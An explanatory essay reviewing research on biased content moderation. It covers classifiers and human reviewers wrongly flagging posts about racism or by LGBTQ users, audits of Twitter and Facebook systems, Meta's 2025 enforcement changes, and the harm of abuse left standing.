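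In a 2024 study, researchers examined real posts from a neighbourhood-based social media platform, including posts in which people described being targets of racism. They ran the posts through five widely used moderation algorithms from major online platforms, including recent large language models. Both the algorithms and human users flagged the posts describing racism as toxic disproportionately often.

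Someone describing racism usually has to name a racial group, and may repeat an insult or criticise the person who said it. Abusive posts do the same things. The algorithms flagged these posts, but this does not show that the platform deleted them. Because people and software agreed, the bias may not come only from word embeddings. If users report posts describing racism and moderators uphold the reports, a classifier trained on those decisions will learn to flag such posts, even if its embeddings are unbiased.

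In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who witnessed this kind of suppression came to see the community, and their own place in it, more negatively. So a wrongful removal can affect people other than the post's author.

When the researchers reframed the platform's guidelines, people across the political spectrum silenced fewer of these posts. This suggests that part of the human bias depends on how a platform words its rules. Similarly, online workers called fewer African American English (AAE) tweets offensive after reading a note about the dialect. A language model with the same reframed guidelines in its prompt might respond differently from people.

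### Removals that users remember

Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, asked social media users about posts and accounts that platforms had removed for reasons the users disagreed with. They analysed answers from 909 people statistically and from 207 people in more depth. Three groups reported removals more often than others, but the type of content removed differed between these groups.

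| Group | Typical removed content | The researchers' reading |
|---|---|---|
| Political conservatives | Offensive or allegedly offensive posts, misinformation, posts about Covid, adult content, hate speech | Often broke the site's rules |
| Transgender people | Posts treated as "adult" despite following the rules, criticism of dominant groups such as men or white people, posts about trans or queer issues | Often allowed, or in a grey area |
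| Black people | Posts about racial justice or racism | Often allowed, or in a grey area |

False positives and grey areas need different remedies. Facebook and Tumblr explicitly allow nudity in posts about trans surgery, so if either removes one as pornography, it has misapplied its own rule, and a more accurate classifier could help. "Men are trash" is a harder case because it insults a group defined by sex, but its author may be venting to friends about domestic violence. Someone has to decide what the rule should be before a classifier can apply it.

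The survey is weak evidence about how often platforms make mistakes. It relies on people's memories and their own descriptions of what they posted, and platforms often give vague reasons for a removal or none at all. Haimson and colleagues decided to focus on these three groups only after finding that they reported the most removals, and groups chosen that way tend to look more extreme than they are. The researchers also say they take a "social justice perspective" centred on oppressed people, which may have influenced which posts they placed in the grey area.

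Groups also differ in what they post. Haimson and colleagues cite research on YouTube in which right-leaning videos had more of their comments moderated but also had more misinformation, hate speech and extreme partisanship. A follow-up found that left-leaning and right-leaning videos were equally likely to have comments moderated. A fair test for Black and transgender users would need the same kind of comparison, using both the posts that were removed and those that stayed up.

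Some of the removals the paper discusses have little to do with text classifiers. Facebook closed trans people's accounts under its "real name" policy, and Tinder closed others after users reported them as fake.

### Friendly insults and polite hatred

Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, used Perspective to score tweets by drag queens and white nationalists. Perspective rated many of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than the white nationalists'. Drag queens often exchange insults with friends, a practice linguists call mock impoliteness, which helps LGBTQ people cope with hostility from others.

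The comparison is striking partly because Perspective scores rudeness, and a white nationalist can argue for a racist policy without being rude. An account's average score is not an error rate. Nor did a high Perspective score lead to removals on Twitter, which had its own models.

Twitter's staff audited one of those models themselves. *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues, 2022) examines the company's English model for "marginal abuse", meaning tweets that are unpleasant but don't break the rules. If a tweet scored above a threshold, Twitter left it up but stopped recommending it to people who didn't follow its author. The score also affected the order of replies, so a false positive meant fewer people saw the tweet.

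Most audits start from a list of identity terms, but Yee and colleagues built their list from a model's errors. They took human-labelled tweets, found the ones that the model being audited had wrongly flagged, and trained a simple linear model to predict from a tweet's words whether it would be a false positive. Then they read through the 350 words with the highest weights out of the 6,313 in the linear model.

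The words included identity terms such as "gay", "Muslim" and "Black", slurs that some communities have reclaimed, and "racist" and "privileged", which the team took as signs of possible counter-speech. They also included "white", "male", "republican" and "socialist", so the problem extended beyond marginalised groups. A high weight doesn't show how a person used the word. For example, "racist" could come from a political quarrel as easily as from a reply to abuse.

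One possible cause is how Twitter chose tweets to label for the training data. It chose some at random, with more weight on tweets that many people had seen, and others because the existing model gave them high scores or because users seemed likely to report them. The last row of the table shows tweets that Yee's team added later to reduce the bias.

| How Twitter chose the tweets | Labelled abusive | Labelled acceptable | Share abusive |
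|---|---|---|---|
| At random, weighted by views | 8,175 | 378,415 | 2% |
| High score or likely to attract reports | 39,018 | 89,050 | 30% |
| At random among tweets with listed words | 7,987 | 36,039 | 18% |

By these counts, 83 percent of the abusive examples in the original training data came from the second row. If the old model gave too much weight to a word, it would send more tweets containing that word to the labellers. The abusive ones would strengthen the word's link with abuse, while the harmless uses that the model scored low would mostly stay out of the data.

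Adding tweets reduced the bias only slightly. The gap between the best and worst words on BPSN AUC, a measure that reveals false positives about one group, fell from 0.317 to 0.264, with little loss of overall performance. Scores improved for some words and worsened for others, and the team could not explain the pattern. One possible reason for the weak result is that labellers judged nearly a fifth of the added tweets abusive, whereas almost all the Wikipedia passages that Google's researchers had used for the same purpose were acceptable.

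The audit also treated the human labels as correct. If labellers misread a reclaimed slur as abuse and the model flagged it too, the audit did not count the error as a false positive. The actual false positive rates for such tweets may therefore be higher than the measured rates.

### Facebook's group-neutral rules

Facebook's documented problem began with its rules, which until late 2020 treated a comment such as "White people are stupid" the same way as an antisemitic slur. Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020) described this from internal documents in *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments*. More detail about the company's internal research comes from a later Washington Post investigation, which the Press Herald republished.

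Facebook's researchers asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 examples of hate speech. Of the ten that users rated worst, five attacked Black people and two attacked LGBTQ people. The other three attacked women, Mexicans and white people. White conservatives whom the team visited in Southern states broadly agreed with these ratings.

According to an internal document from April 2020, the software mostly found statements that expressed contempt or disgust for white people and men, or called them inferior. These made up roughly 90 percent of the hate speech subject to removal. Yet in 2019, 55 percent of the content that users reported as most harmful attacked Black people, Muslims, Jews or LGBTQ people.

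The researchers attributed the mismatch partly to the neutral rules and partly to the frequency of comments like "men are pigs", which the software had become good at finding. Facebook had also stopped the software from deleting many slurs automatically, because the software couldn't identify when members of a community were using them in a friendly way. This change protected people who use reclaimed slurs but also left up slurs that other people aimed at them.

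The same rules also affected people who were discussing racism. Lace Watkins, who ran an anti-racism page with 10,000 members, learned to write "wipipo" because posts containing "white" kept disappearing. Tamela Gordon, who ran a private group for about 115 Black women, said members avoided "white" and phrases that paired "hate" with "men". These are individual accounts, but in 2019 a civil rights audit commissioned by Facebook also found that the company was removing posts in which people spoke out about discrimination.

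The researchers proposed that the software should automatically delete hate speech only when it attacked Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQ people or people of mixed race. It would still delete direct threats against anyone, and the team hoped to add other groups later. Executives rejected most of the proposal in February 2020. In October, engineers announced a narrower change, under which the software stopped automatically deleting contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans. Such comments still broke the rules, and users could still report them. According to Dwoskin and colleagues, the change reduced deletions by about 10,000 a day.

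Facebook said it removed 27 million pieces of hate speech in the last three months of 2020, according to Stanford HAI. That is about 290,000 a day, so the change affected only around 3 percent of removals. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that 90 percent of removable hate speech was about white people and men. The 90 percent figure may describe a narrower category or a short period, and the Post's reporters couldn't establish the time frame, so it is better evidence of the direction of the problem than of its size.

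Facebook spokesman Andy Stone defended rejecting the full proposal, saying it would have led to fewer automatic removals of, for example, claims that women are inferior. It would have had that effect because it left out women and Mexicans. Two people familiar with the debate told the Post that executives also feared seeming to favour some vulnerable groups over others, and a document prepared for one executive contained a warning about a backlash from "conservative partners".

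None of the causes described in these documents involves word associations from general text. Biased embeddings could have added to the errors, but the company's rules and its choices about what to delete automatically are enough to explain most of the pattern.

### Which part of the system failed?

User reports can introduce bias before any moderator or classifier sees a post. *Who Gets Flagged?*, an experiment on bias in reporting, explains that platforms rely partly on users to find offensive posts, so users influence which posts get reviewed. Bias can also leave some groups with less protection from posts that they consider toxic. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026), which combines judgements from 16,221 people in the United States with a simulation of moderation, finds this effect when the people whose judgements feed the system don't represent everyone. The simulation isolates this cause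 and doesn't copy any real platform, so it can't show how large the effect is in practice.

Human reviewers also make errors. To protect privacy, Facebook did not show its reviewers the comments, photographs or profile picture around a post. A reviewer judging a reclaimed slur therefore had little more context than the software.

Some wrongful removals may be caused by ordinary technical faults. *Caught in the Filter* (Jiang, 2026) cites an ABC News report from January 2025 in which Meta blamed a technical error for removing posts by LGBTQIA+ groups. Without Meta's records, outsiders can't check whether a classifier was involved.

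To separate these causes, a researcher would need to know who or what first flagged each post, the classifier's score, the reviewer's decision, the rule applied and the author's group. Platforms rarely release such records. When Facebook's civil rights auditors asked about hate speech, the company said it did not record which groups the posts attacked, although its own researchers had collected some of this data. Tech Policy Press' *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform Censorship?* reviews eight years of research on political bias in moderation and lists limited cooperation from platforms and frequent algorithm changes among the obstacles.

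Outsiders can sometimes isolate the software's effect by testing it directly. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* tested AutoMod, the automatic chat filter on the live-streaming site Twitch, by sending it more than 107,000 comments from four datasets through accounts the researchers had created. Nobody else was using those chats, so other users' reports could not affect the results. AutoMod let hateful messages through and blocked harmless, empowering ones. This method shows how a filter in actual use handles test comments, but not how often real users write similar ones.

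### Abuse left standing

Platforms' headline figures are a poor guide to how much abuse the platforms miss. Facebook said that its software found 97 percent of the hate speech it removed in late 2020 before any user reported it. Suppose users write 1,000 hateful posts and the platform removes 100 of them, including 97 that its software found before anyone reported them. The platform can truthfully report a rate of 97 percent while 900 hateful posts stay up.

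Abuse that moderation misses also does harm. *Social media use, online racism, and mental health among Black Emerging Adults* links the use of Reddit, X and TikTok to greater exposure to racism among young Black adults, and links that exposure to a higher risk of mental health problems. Abuse can silence people too. Malkia Cyril, an activist who ran two Black Lives Matter pages on Facebook, gave them up after relentless harassment that included death threats. This limited what other people could read in much the same way as removing her posts would have.

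The main argument against simply using less automation is that moderation helps keep users safe. The Lawyers' Committee's *Comment to FTC Censorship RFI* (2025), a civil rights group's reply to a US government inquiry into platform "censorship", compares moderation to the basic safety that customers expect in a restaurant. UMSI, the University of Michigan's School of Information, published a similar warning that harassment of trans people on Twitter would probably increase without well-enforced rules that take account of their experience.

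The argument holds even if a classifier treats all groups equally. Suppose it catches 80 percent of the abuse aimed at each group, and group A receives 100 abusive posts while group B receives 400. Group A then sees 20 abusive posts and group B sees 80. If the platform relaxes the classifier so that it catches only 60 percent, group A sees 20 more and group B sees 80 more.

Another drawback of relying on user reports instead is that someone has to see the abuse before reporting it, and that person is often its target. User reports would not end wrongful removals either, because people also flag posts that describe racism disproportionately often.

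There is limited direct evidence on what happens when platforms moderate less. *X under Musk's leadership* reports substantial hate on the site after Elon Musk bought it. It also cites studies showing that overall hate speech on Reddit fell after the site banned hateful communities, and that followers of prominent offensive accounts on X posted less toxic content after X banned those accounts. Those studies support removing the worst accounts and communities, but they don't show that automatically deleting individual posts has the same benefit.

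### Automated removal since Meta's 2025 changes

In January 2025, Meta announced that its automated systems would concentrate on illegal content and serious violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and fraud. For less serious violations, it would generally wait for a user's report. It also loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. Meta cited mistakes as one reason for the changes, and estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 might have been wrong.

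In its integrity report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. Over the same period, bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 percent of views to 0.07–0.08 percent. A less active classifier should make fewer wrongful removals and let through more abuse. But Meta's rules changed at the same time, and some posts that used to count as hate speech no longer counted as violations, so the figures can't show how much more hostility people saw. They also don't show which groups benefited from the fall in mistakes or received the extra abuse.

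Since then, Meta has begun replacing human reviewers with more advanced AI systems. Unlike Facebook's human reviewers in 2020, these systems could read the conversation around a reclaimed slur if Meta gives them access to it. But if similar models handle both the first decision and the appeal, they may make the same mistake twice.

The choice of model affects which groups are protected. Researchers at the Annenberg School for Communication compared seven systems, including Perspective, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's moderation service. They often disagreed about identical hate speech, and the disagreements were larger for some groups than others. Neil Fasching, one of the researchers, thinks it "highly likely" that Facebook, Instagram and X use or are seriously considering these or similar systems, but the platforms don't say which systems they use.

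The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated systems' accuracy and figures on complaints, but not to break these down by users' race, gender or dialect. Even with such a breakdown, appeals would be an unreliable guide to bias. If a platform wrongly removes 100 posts from each of two groups, and 40 people in one group appeal but only 10 in the other, a perfect appeals process will record four times as many mistakes against the first group. People who expect the platform to ignore them are probably less likely to appeal, so the groups with the worst experience of moderation could appear to have the fewest wrongful removals.
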